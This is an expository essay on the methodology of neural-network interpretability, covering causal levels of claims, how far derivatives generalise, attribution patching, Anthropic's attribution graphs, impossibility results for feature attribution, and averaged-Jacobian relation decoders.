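Suppose the exchange worked on 90% of one-sentence film reviews and nowhere else. That would be a narrow rule with exceptions, and Hempel required an explanation to include a law. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) argues that such a rule can still explain, because invariance, unlike lawfulness, comes in degrees. A rule can continue to hold under a relevant class of changes even if it has exceptions or applies only over a limited range of places and times.

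Suppose a spring stretches two centimetres for every kilogram hung from it, up to ten kilograms, and deforms permanently beyond that. The rule explains why a three-kilogram weight stretches the spring by six centimetres, because it also gives the right answer for two kilograms or four. It still explains the stretch at three kilograms even though it fails at twenty. "Storms follow a falling barometer" holds in far more places than the spring rule, but pushing the barometer's needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm, so the barometer doesn't explain the storm.

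A claim about a network can therefore be explanatory on a small domain, but its author has to state the range of inputs and the range of interventions it covers. The range of interventions is easier to forget. In the exchange, the new position along the direction comes from a real review. Tigges and colleagues also added growing multiples of the negative direction to a positive review, and the model's continuations became steadily more negative. They were wary of this second method because it can push activations outside their usual range. Success with one kind of intervention is some evidence about the other, but not conclusive evidence.

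The author also has to describe the domain without referring to whether the explanation works there. Describing it as "reviews on which the direction works" would make the claim true by definition. Tigges and colleagues did a milder version of this when they removed the 17% of reviews that pythia-1.4b misclassified. That is a sensible way to run the test, but the result covers only the remaining reviews, and nobody can identify those from the text alone.

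An engineer knows in advance that a spring's rule will fail when the load gets too heavy, but nobody knew beforehand what would make the sentiment direction fail. The Treebank reviews have more varied wording than the templates, and the researchers also used a different prompt format and compared different answer words. Any of these could account for part of the drop from 100% to 53.5%.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

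The four claims about sentiment also differ in the kind of question they answer. Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe as seeing, doing and imagining. With $h$ for an activation and $y$ for the verdict, they are:

- Association, $P(y \mid h)$. If we see that the activation is at the positive end of the direction, how likely is a positive verdict?
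- Intervention, $P(y \mid do(h=h'))$. If we move the activation to the negative end, how likely is a positive verdict then?
- Counterfactual, $y_{h\leftarrow h'}$. This review got a positive verdict. Would it still have got one if its activation had been at the negative end?

Answers at one level do not in general settle questions at a higher one. For instance, a successful probe is evidence only of association. The difference between intervention and counterfactual is less obvious, but a drug trial can illustrate it. Suppose half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure some patients and harm an equal number of others. A trial can't distinguish these possibilities, because no patient can be both treated and untreated on the same occasion.

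In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply Pearl's levels to neural networks. They argue that patching supports claims about average effects over a set of prompts, but that claims about what the output would have been for the same prompt remain largely unverifiable. The second part seems too strong for activations. To compute a counterfactual, Pearl infers the hidden factors behind what happened, changes one variable, and recomputes the result with those factors fixed. A network has no hidden factors to infer, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed.

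Their warning does apply to counterfactuals about concepts. The question "Would the verdict have been different if the network had taken this review to be negative?" has no clear answer until someone shows which change to the activations amounts to that and nothing else. Another version of their abstract describes counterfactuals as predictions about unseen examples, which is a separate problem about the domain.

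Tests that change one component and look for an effect also have limitations, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two. These tests miss a head that has a backup, and they can mislead about chains of components because dependence is not transitive. For example, an early head might raise a later unit's value from 1 to 2, while the unit affects the output only when its value is above 5. The head affects the unit, and the unit can affect the output, but the head doesn't affect the output, so a claim about a whole path requires a test of the whole path.

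### From sensitivity at one input to a general role

Joshi and colleagues use three ideas to compare a claim with its evidence. One is the *estimand*, the quantity that a study is meant to measure. They ask whether a paper's method measures the quantity that its wording implies.

An *equivalence class* is a set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For example, rotating an autoencoder's internal coordinates and reversing the rotation before decoding leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. Low error alone therefore cannot show which coordinates the network uses. How much this matters depends on the purpose. Steering may need only the right subspace for a concept, while editing one fact needs the right individual coordinates.

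*Transportability*, an idea from Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, is the question of when a causal relation found in one setting holds in another. In a simple case, two collections of reviews differ only in how common each kind of review $z$ is. The effect in the new collection, marked with an asterisk, is then

$$P^*(y\mid do(h'))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(h'),z)\,P^*(z)$$

Suppose the exchange reverses 100% of verdicts on plain reviews and 30% on reviews containing "but". If 40% of the new reviews contain "but", the exchange should reverse $0.6\times 100\%+0.4\times 30\%=72\%$ of their verdicts. The calculation assumes that the exchange reverses the same share of verdicts on each kind of review in both collections, and that the first collection included every kind. The template prompts contained only one kind of sentence, so reweighting those results could not have predicted the Treebank result.

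The table below applies their list of common gaps to sentiment.

| Evidence | Tempting conclusion | Why it doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews have high values along a direction | The direction causes the verdict | Something else may affect both |
| A probe can read sentiment from an activation | The network uses that information | Later layers may ignore it |
| Changing a component changes the verdict | The verdict requires that component | Another route may lead to the same verdict |
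| One circuit reproduces the behaviour | It is *the* circuit | Other circuits may reproduce it too |
| One direction predicts sentiment best | Sentiment has one dimension | It may fill a larger subspace |
| An autoencoder rebuilds activations accurately | Its features are the network's own | Other features may do equally well |
| The output is sensitive to one word in one review | The word plays that role everywhere | Its effect may differ in other reviews |

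The last row matters most for a claim about a whole network. The evidence is typically a slope at one input $x_0$, or the change in output when someone removes part $i$ of that input. For the general claim, Joshi and colleagues ask for an average effect over a stated distribution,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[f(x)-f(x^{\setminus i})\big]$$

where $x^{\setminus i}$ is the input without part $i$. They also want to know whether the answer survives other ways of removing it.

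The absolute-value network shows why all of this needs stating. Suppose its inputs are spread evenly from −3 to 3. The slope is 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, so the average slope is zero, even though the output depends on the input everywhere. Replacing the input with 0 lowers the output by 1.5 on average, while replacing it with 3 raises the output by 1.5 on average. All three results are correct, but they measure different things. An average effect can also hide exceptions, just as an average error can, so it supports a claim about typical inputs but not about every input.

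### How often the wording outruns the method

In a pilot study of this problem, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers published between 2021 and 2026. They chose the papers to cover the main methods, without formal sampling. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the first round of coding under human oversight. It assigned each method to one of Pearl's levels, and each claim to a level based on its wording. Probing counted as association and patching as intervention. For claims, "correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher level than its method. Hedges such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's level.

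One claim had no method to code. Of the other 185, 86 (46.5%) had no gap, 76 (41.1%) had a gap of one level and 23 (12.4%) had a gap of two. So 53.5% had a gap, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. The rate was nearly the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't seem to be the reason for the gaps. Recoding the 12 claims whose gap rested only on a conventional verb or on the word "the" lowered the rate to 47.0%.

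Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, then coded the same claims with the same instructions. The researchers measured agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. They had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance. Alpha was 0.66 for the methods, but only 0.56 for both the claims and the size of the gap. All seven models gave the same level to only 34.4% of the claims. The share of claims in which a model found a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, and was 41.9% for Opus 4.5 when it worked from a fixed prompt.

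The instructions may be part of the problem, because the coding rules treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Under the checklist, a probe would be enough to support the claim, so there would be no gap. The 53.5% is therefore not a dependable rate of overstatement, and Joshi and colleagues warn against reading it as evidence that the findings are unreliable. It is more informative that the models, even with the same rules, often differed on what an author was claiming.

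Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state the assumptions under which an experiment would single out the proposed mechanism. In ten papers, a single coder found no section devoted to such assumptions. Five of the papers offered a score, such as a patching effect, as causal support without saying what else had to be true. An audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they would probably have missed one.

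Lin and Liu's point doesn't depend on the counts. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: that the chosen components include every causal pathway, that patching doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway, and that the output measure captures the behaviour being studied. Dormant pathways are a real concern for the sentiment direction, because DAS searches for the direction that changes the answer most. Lin and Liu want authors to number their assumptions, give evidence for each, say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. Such a list would be a good sixth entry for the template.

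### Whether researchers need this much precision

One objection is that interpretability is engineering, and that results matter more than careful wording. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for judging methods by their success on proxy tasks, which are chosen because progress on them should help with a larger goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal.

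The reply is right about some goals. A company that wants to sort customer emails by sentiment can test its probe on customer emails, and it doesn't need to know which explanation of the probe's success is true. But if the company is concerned about a failure too rare to appear in any test, it needs a reason to expect the test result to carry over. The causal framework has not been shown to supply that reason. Its proponents give an example of a failure that it would have made predictable, but researchers had already found that failure, and they leave predictions made in advance to future work.

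Joshi and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Pietro Barbiero and colleagues to define interpretability by symmetries. Under this proposal, if two internal descriptions of a network produce the same behaviour, the explanation should mean the same for both. For instance, doubling a unit's output and halving the weights applied to it should leave the explanation unchanged. Joshi and colleagues consider the proposal compatible with their own approach, but they object that it doesn't show how breaking a symmetry leads to the failures of actual methods, and that symmetries people find natural may hide structure they don't find natural. The first objection is fair. The second also applies to their own approach, which often relies on assumptions such as sparsity or independence that may fit human expectations better than they fit networks.

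Lin and Liu consider the risk that authors would fill in any required section mechanically, and they would like reviewers to tell real assumptions from boilerplate. Authors could also fill in a statement of domain mechanically, writing "English text" even though the Treebank results already contradict that for the sentiment direction. "One-sentence film reviews that pythia-1.4b classifies correctly" is narrower and less impressive, but another researcher could collect new examples and test the claim the same day.

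## Establishing what a derivative shows at one input

The narrowest claims about a network cover one input and the inputs very close to it, and researchers usually support these claims with a derivative. They run the network on a prompt, compute how fast the output changes as some activation changes, and conclude that the activation matters for that prompt. Derivatives are easy to obtain because the software that trains networks already computes them. What a derivative shows about any other input depends on how quickly the derivative changes near the original input and whether the researcher has altered it to make it easier to read.

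### How far a slope reaches

Let $f$ be the network's output, $x$ an input and $J(x)$ the Jacobian at that input. The tangent approximation predicts the output after a change $d$ as if the slopes at $x$ continued to hold:

$$f(x+d)\approx f(x)+J(x)\,d$$

The true change comes from adding up the slopes along the straight line from $x$ to $x+d$:

$$f(x+d)-f(x)=\int_0^1 J(x+td)\,d\;\mathrm{d}t$$

So the error comes entirely from the difference between $J(x+td)$ and $J(x)$ along the way. Suppose the Jacobian changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. After a fraction $t$ of the journey it has changed by at most $Lt|d|$, and therefore

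$$\big|f(x+d)-f(x)-J(x)\,d\big|\;\le\;\int_0^1 Lt\,|d|^2\,\mathrm{d}t\;=\;\frac{L}{2}|d|^2$$

If $L=5$ and a researcher will tolerate an error of 0.1, then $2.5\,|d|^2$ must be at most 0.1, which gives a radius of 0.2. Tightening the tolerance to 0.01 reduces the radius to about 0.063. The error may stay within the tolerance beyond that radius, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

$L$ is hard to find because it has to hold everywhere between $x$ and $x+d$, and the Jacobian at $x$ contains no information about its own rate of change. A researcher can compute Jacobians at nearby points, but the largest rate of change they find is only a lower bound on $L$, since the Jacobian may change faster between those points. Papers that report slopes for large models rarely give a value of $L$, so the radius is usually unknown.

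### Exact inside a region, uninformative outside it

Networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero, are a special case because the tangent approximation is exact within any region where the same units are on. The first unit of the absolute-value network is a ReLU. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, note that every ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each unit is either on or off at any input. As long as no unit switches, every layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, so the whole network does the same.

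Suppose a network with one input computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$. At 0.9 the output is 0.9 and the slope is 1, so the tangent approximation predicts 1.1 at the input 1.1. The actual output is 0.1, because the second unit switches on at 1 and the slope drops to −9. Measuring slopes between 0 and 1 could not have revealed this, since the weight of −10 multiplies zero throughout that region. With several inputs, neighbouring pieces must meet at their boundary, so their slopes match along it but can differ by any amount across it. Because the Jacobian jumps at the boundary, no finite $L$ covers both sides.

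For a ReLU network, at least, the safe radius is easy to compute. Inside a region, the input $z_j$ to each unit is a linear function of $x$, so unit $j$ would switch at a distance of $|z_j|/|\nabla z_j|$. The tangent approximation is exact within the smallest of these distances, which is 0.1 in the example. A network with many thousands of units will probably have one very close to switching, which makes the radius tiny, although a single switch may hardly affect the output.

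Transformers don't have such regions. Softmax and normalisation curve everywhere, and most current models replace the ReLU with a smooth function.

### Reproducing the output exactly

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) writes a transformer's computation on a given prompt as a single linear map. It treats each operation as a product $A(x)\,x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ depends on the input, and then holds $A$ fixed at its value for that prompt.

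Swish, the smooth function in the Qwen 3 models, multiplies $x$ by $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, a number between 0 and 1, so Golden freezes the sigmoid. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size, so he freezes the divisor. An attention head takes a weighted sum of values, which are linear in the input, so he freezes the weights. With these parts frozen, and with no constant terms in the linear layers, the whole network becomes linear in the input vectors $x_i$, one for each token:

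$$y=\sum_i J_i^{+}(x)\,x_i$$

Golden calls the matrices $J_i^{+}$ the detached Jacobian, after the programming command that excludes a quantity from the calculation of slopes. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", they reproduce the model's final vector with a relative error below $10^{-13}$ in 64-bit arithmetic. Golden shows this for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models up to Qwen 3 14B, and for Phi 4, OLMo 2 and others in an appendix. His earlier preprint, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), covers models up to a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B, with errors of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit. An error that shrinks as the arithmetic gets more precise is almost certainly rounding, so the reconstruction is exact.

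But a map that exactly reconstructs a network's output at one input can still mispredict the outputs at nearby inputs. For example, a Swish unit outputs 0.731 at $x=1$. Freezing its sigmoid there gives the map $0.731\,x$, which matches that output but has a slope of 0.731. The unit's true slope at $x=1$ is 0.928, because increasing $x$ also increases the sigmoid, which the frozen map holds constant.

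| Input | Swish | Tangent taken at 1 | Frozen map taken at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.1 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.804 |
| −1 | −0.269 | −1.124 | −0.731 |

At 1.1, the frozen map's error is about 14 times the tangent's. The ratio grows closer to 1, because the tangent's error shrinks with the square of the distance and the frozen map's only in proportion to it. At −1 both are badly wrong, though the frozen map happens to be less so. The Taylor bound allows for a tangent error this large. The slope of Swish changes by at most 0.5 per unit, so the error at a distance of 2 could be as large as 1 (it is 0.855). The same bound guarantees that the tangent's error stays within 0.1 for inputs up to about 0.63 from 1.

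Golden also tests the ordinary Jacobian and finds that $J(x)\,x$ is far from the model's output. This test suits only the detached Jacobian, so it doesn't show which of the two is more accurate. For the Swish unit, the ordinary Jacobian correctly gives the slope as 0.928, but multiplying it by the input also gives 0.928, which isn't the output. The tangent approximation doesn't require $J(x)\,x$ to equal $f(x)$. They are equal only for special functions, such as ReLU networks without constant terms, where doubling the input doubles the output.

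There is also more than one way to freeze a network. Suppose it multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Freezing the first factor gives the map $x_2$, attributing the whole output to the second input, while freezing the second gives $x_1$, attributing it to the first. Both maps return exactly 1, but the product's true slope is 1 for each input. The MLPs in Llama 3 contain a similar product, a Swish of one linear function times another linear function. Golden freezes the Swish. Freezing the other factor and the sigmoid inside the Swish would give an equally exact reconstruction, but generally with different matrices. An exact match therefore can't show which matrices describe how the model computed its output.

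The matrices do seem to contain something meaningful. Golden splits each one into pairs of an input direction and an output direction, ordered by strength, and translates the directions into tokens. On the Marin prompt, the later layers of Qwen 3 14B give words like "bridge", "highway" and "exit". Over 100 short phrases, a single pair accounted for nearly all of the effect of the first token's matrix in both Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. He also computes a matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" at a middle layer and applies it to other prompts, which makes Qwen 3 8B continue "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. He counts this as validation, but it's weak, because a matrix dominated by one output direction will push towards that direction whatever vector it multiplies. The experiment probably shows only that the matrix contains the "Bridge" direction, which the exact reconstruction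 on "The Golden Gate" already implied.

Golden says that each matrix holds only at the prompt it was computed from and would be extremely different a short distance away. He suggests that this matters less for language models, since real inputs are tokens and nobody needs the vectors in between. That is fair, but each matrix still covers only one prompt. To learn what the model would do with "Oakland" in place of "Marin", we would have to compute a new matrix, and running the model would be quicker. On Woodward's account, a description doesn't explain much if we can't use it to work out what would happen with a different input.

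### Estimating a patch from a slope

Activation patching is slow because every activation needs its own run. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), this is why researchers developed attribution patching, which uses derivatives to estimate what patching would do.

Let $h$ be an activation on the "Mary and John" prompt, $h'$ the same activation on a prompt with "Sue" in place of "Mary", and $m$ the score of "Mary". Patching measures $m(h')-m(h)$. Attribution patching runs both prompts to get $h$ and $h'$, works backwards once from the score to get its slope with respect to every activation, and multiplies:

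$$m(h')-m(h)\;\approx\;\nabla m(h)\cdot(h'-h)$$

Two forward runs and one backward run give an estimate for every activation in the network. Unlike Golden's method, this one omits nothing from the slopes, but it assumes that the slope stays the same from $h$ to $h'$, and the calculation doesn't measure the resulting error. By the Taylor bound, the error can be as large as $(L/2)|h'-h|^2$, and two prompts with different names can easily produce activations that are far apart.

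The Swish unit from the earlier example has an activation of 1 on one prompt and −1 on the other. Patching from 1 to −1 lowers the output by exactly 1, but attribution patching estimates a drop of 1.86. Patching from −1 to 1 raises the output by 1, but attribution patching estimates a rise of only 0.14 because the slope at −1 is 0.072. The estimated effect is therefore nearly twice the true effect or about a seventh of it, depending on which prompt supplies the slope.

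Attribution patching is therefore useful mainly for shortlisting activations, which a researcher can then check with real patches. The check catches activations whose effects were overestimated, but it misses any that sit on a flat stretch like the one near −1, because those never make the shortlist. Ameisen and colleagues mention later work that improves the gradient approximation.

### Attribution graphs

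*Circuit Tracing* uses derivatives much more ambitiously. A team at Anthropic published it in March 2025 with a set of case studies, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The papers' attribution graphs trace how a model gets from one prompt to one output token. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that the state is Texas, or it might have just memorised the answer.

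The method starts by training a replacement for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of sparse features that each read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and the later ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team used 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token. The replacement is imperfect. In a smaller 18-layer research model, it gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. (Ameisen and colleagues had restricted the set to prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which makes it harder than average text.)

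The second step adapts the replacement to one prompt. The researchers freeze the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalisation steps at the values they take on that prompt. They also add a constant to the features' reconstruction of each MLP's output to correct its error. The adapted version reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly, for much the same reason that Golden's matrices do. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that the adapted version uses the same mechanism as the model. They compare it with a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

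With so much frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, the edge from it to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ is the derivative of $t$'s total input with respect to $a_s$, with the frozen parts held constant. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Each feature still has a threshold below which it stays off, so the graph as a whole isn't linear. The researchers then prune it, which typically removes nine nodes in ten and about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains, and they group similar features by hand. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "say Austin". There is also a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model appears to do both.

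The constants from the second step appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own. They let a reader see how much of the computation the features miss, which is an advantage over attribution patching. In the research model's graph for "Examiner interviews are available via" (the answer is "telephone"), about 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't determine what caused the refusal.

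Error nodes don't account for what the graph misses by freezing attention patterns. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show why the model attended to that token, which is the interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this limitation makes a graph "essentially useless". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the method to explain attention patterns in terms of features as well.

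### Checking the graphs by intervention

Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis about the original model and test it on that model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker while the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring any of these effects.

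The swap is better evidence than the graph. The change is far too large for the Taylor comparison to cover, and the result is what we would expect if the model used the "Texas" step. However, Ameisen and colleagues point out that interventions are nearly certain to confirm a direct edge, since the edge already describes a fixed linear effect and the experiments also hold attention fixed. The real test is whether the effect continues down the chain. The researchers also tend to choose the layer where an intervention works best, and they often have to push features to negative multiples of their normal values to change the output.

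Their broader checks on the research model covered 20 prompts. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. They also made the same change in the adapted replacement and in the original model. One layer later, the two effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the squared error was already about 40% of the effect's squared size. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph therefore shows fairly well which features matter on a prompt, but it is a poor guide to the size of an effect many layers later.

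Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a judgement, not a measured accuracy, and they describe the published cases as a biased sample that proves certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts. Even a simple behaviour can involve different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They would like graphs that hold everywhere, but say that theirs are only "locally valid".

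### What attributions can't reveal

Golden's matrices and Anthropic's edges both split an output, or a feature's input, into contributions that add up to the total. Many older methods split an output into contributions from the features of the input, such as an applicant's income or the pixels of an X-ray. Two of the most popular, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the input with a baseline, which might be a black image or the average over the training data. Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's distance from its baseline value by the average slope for that feature between the baseline and the input. People often read a feature's contribution as a guide to what would happen if that feature changed.

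Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this reading can fail completely. Their theorems apply to attribution methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

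A single feature is enough to show the problem, because completeness then determines its attribution. Suppose the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. One model computes $x$. Another computes $2x$ up to 0.75 and $3-2x$ after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both models. But near the input, raising the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Changing the first model only far from the input, so that it outputs −9 at the baseline, raises the attribution to 10 but leaves the model's behavior near the input unchanged.

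Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this. For any behaviour near an input and any number, there is a model with that behaviour and that number as its attribution. It follows that a person who sees only the attribution can't reliably tell two candidate behaviours apart. If specificity is the chance of correctly accepting one behaviour, and sensitivity the chance of correctly detecting the other, both in the worst case over models, then

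$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

and someone who ignores the model and flips a coin does equally well.

The theorem first assumes that there is room to vary the feature around the input and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that follow either behaviour near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of modest size satisfy the second assumption.

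Training doesn't produce arbitrary functions, so the worst case may never arise in practice. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They checked whether explanation methods could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

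The theorem has several exceptions. If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover it correctly. If someone knows enough about the training to rule out most functions, the richness assumption fails. Running the model repeatedly with changed inputs also works, though the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect at least 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%, provided the output never changes faster than the input.

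The ordinary gradient is also exempt, for small enough changes. Bilodeau and colleagues state that within some radius $\delta$, the gradient perfectly separates models whose output changes by at most $\delta\varepsilon/2$ from models whose output changes by more than $\delta\varepsilon$. As they word it, the same radius works for a whole class of models. That seems to need an extra condition, because for any radius fixed in advance, a piecewise linear model can be flat at the input and then rise steeply just inside that radius. A shared bound $L$ on how fast the models' slopes change would be enough, since any $\delta$ up to $\varepsilon/(2L)$ is then small enough by the Taylor bound. The exemption therefore depends on the unknown $L$, as the gradient's other guarantees do.

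*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that attribute to groups. The product of two inputs suggests why groups help, since crediting the pair avoids an arbitrary split between the factors. The paper contrasts its simple functions with the complex ones it attributes to Bilodeau and colleagues. This seems unfair, because their counterexamples need only a few linear pieces.

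### What a derivative licenses

Suppose a researcher computes the slope of the score of "Mary" with respect to the copying head's output on one prompt. With a proven $L$, the researcher can claim that, on this prompt, the tangent approximation predicts the score to within $(L/2)r^2$ for every change to the head's output of length at most $r$. Without $L$, the researcher can claim only that the prediction becomes accurate for small enough changes, or report how accurate it was for the changes they tried.

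Replacing the head's output with its output from the "Sue" prompt, or replacing a word, is usually not a small change. The slope can suggest the effect of either replacement, but establishing that effect requires running the network with the replacement made. Averaging Jacobians over many prompts, as the Jacobian lens does, doesn't enlarge the radius within which the linear approximation holds at any of them.

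## Combining explanations of many inputs into one

Suppose a researcher has computed a tangent approximation at each of a thousand inputs. Each approximation is accurate near its own input, so together they cover a thousand small regions and leave the rest of the domain uncovered. The researcher could average the approximations and hope that the average describes the network, add more approximations until they cover the whole domain, or look for overlapping regions and try to join them into larger ones.

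### Averaging slopes

Explanations that are each exact near their own inputs can average to one that predicts the network's output less accurately than the best constant guess. With inputs spread evenly from −3 to 3, the absolute-value network's slopes average to zero. Its tangent line is $y=x$ at any positive input and $y=-x$ at any negative input, so the two lines average to $y=0$. This average predicts an output of 0 for every input and has a mean squared error of 3, while always guessing 1.5 has a mean squared error of 0.75.

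If someone adds the same small amount to every input, the average output does change by that amount times the mean slope. Here half the outputs rise, half fall, and the average stays the same. A researcher who wants to add the same small vector to an activation on every prompt can therefore use the mean Jacobian to predict the average effect, but not the effect on any particular prompt.

If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the mean slope also has a second meaning. Let $p$ be the density, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Its derivative is $p'(x)=-\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,p(x)$, so integration by parts gives

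$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x)]=\int f'(x)\,p(x)\,\mathrm{d}x=-\int f(x)\,p'(x)\,\mathrm{d}x=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)f(x)]}{\sigma^2}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,f(x))}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

The last expression is the slope of the least-squares line through the network's inputs and outputs. This result is Stein's lemma, and it holds for any continuous $f$ that doesn't grow too fast. With multiple input variables, the mean Jacobian equals the matrix of the best linear fit. It is surprising that averaging slopes gives this overall fit, since each slope depends only on how $f$ behaves very close to one input.

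The best linear fit may still be a bad one. For the absolute-value network with Gaussian inputs centred on zero, it is a flat line that accounts for none of the variation in the output. The lemma also requires Gaussian inputs. Suppose that half the inputs lie within 0.1 of −1, where the output is always −1, and the other half lie within 0.1 of 1, where the output is always 1. The slope at every input is zero, so the mean slope is zero, but a line with a slope of about 1 fits the data almost perfectly. Activations in a language model may be distributed more like these clusters than like a Gaussian, since they come from a discrete set of texts. A mean Jacobian therefore needs to be tested on new inputs before anyone treats it as a description of the network.

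### Relations decoded by an averaged Jacobian

Given "Miles Davis plays the", a language model has to get from the musician to "trumpet". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one simple function per relation could do this for every musician. Let $s$ be the activation at the last token of the subject, at some middle layer, and let $F(s)$ be the final activation from which the model predicts the object. Their decoder is

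$$F(s)\approx\beta W s+b,\qquad W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(s_i),\qquad b=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(F(s_i)-J(s_i)\,s_i\big)$$

with $n=8$ example subjects. When $\beta=1$, this is exactly the average of eight tangent approximations. But $W$ underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to another, so they scaled it up, by a factor of 2.25 for the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. They blame layer normalisation. The example with two clusters suggests another possible reason, which is that a function can be flatter around each subject than it is between subjects.

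They tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model got right, and counted how often the decoder's top token for a new subject matched the model's. In 48% of the relations, the tokens matched for most subjects. The decoder failed badly on others. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method they tried reproduced more than 6% of its answers. A linear regression trained on the same number of examples did worse overall than the averaged Jacobian, which makes sense because eight examples give the regression only eight points in a 4,096-dimensional space, while each Jacobian contains slopes in every direction.

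Two further experiments suggest that the decoders capture something the model uses. Hernandez and colleagues inverted $W$ to calculate how to change the "Miles Davis" activation so that the model would answer "guitar". Across relations, success at such edits correlated strongly with the decoder's accuracy (0.84) when they chose the layers that were best for editing, but not when they chose the layers that were best for accuracy. They also gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", before asking for the capital. The model ranked the true answer first 2% of the time. The decoder ranked it first 54% of the time when applied to the activation at the last mention of the subject, such as England. So the average of eight slopes could work on a kind of prompt that was not among the eight.

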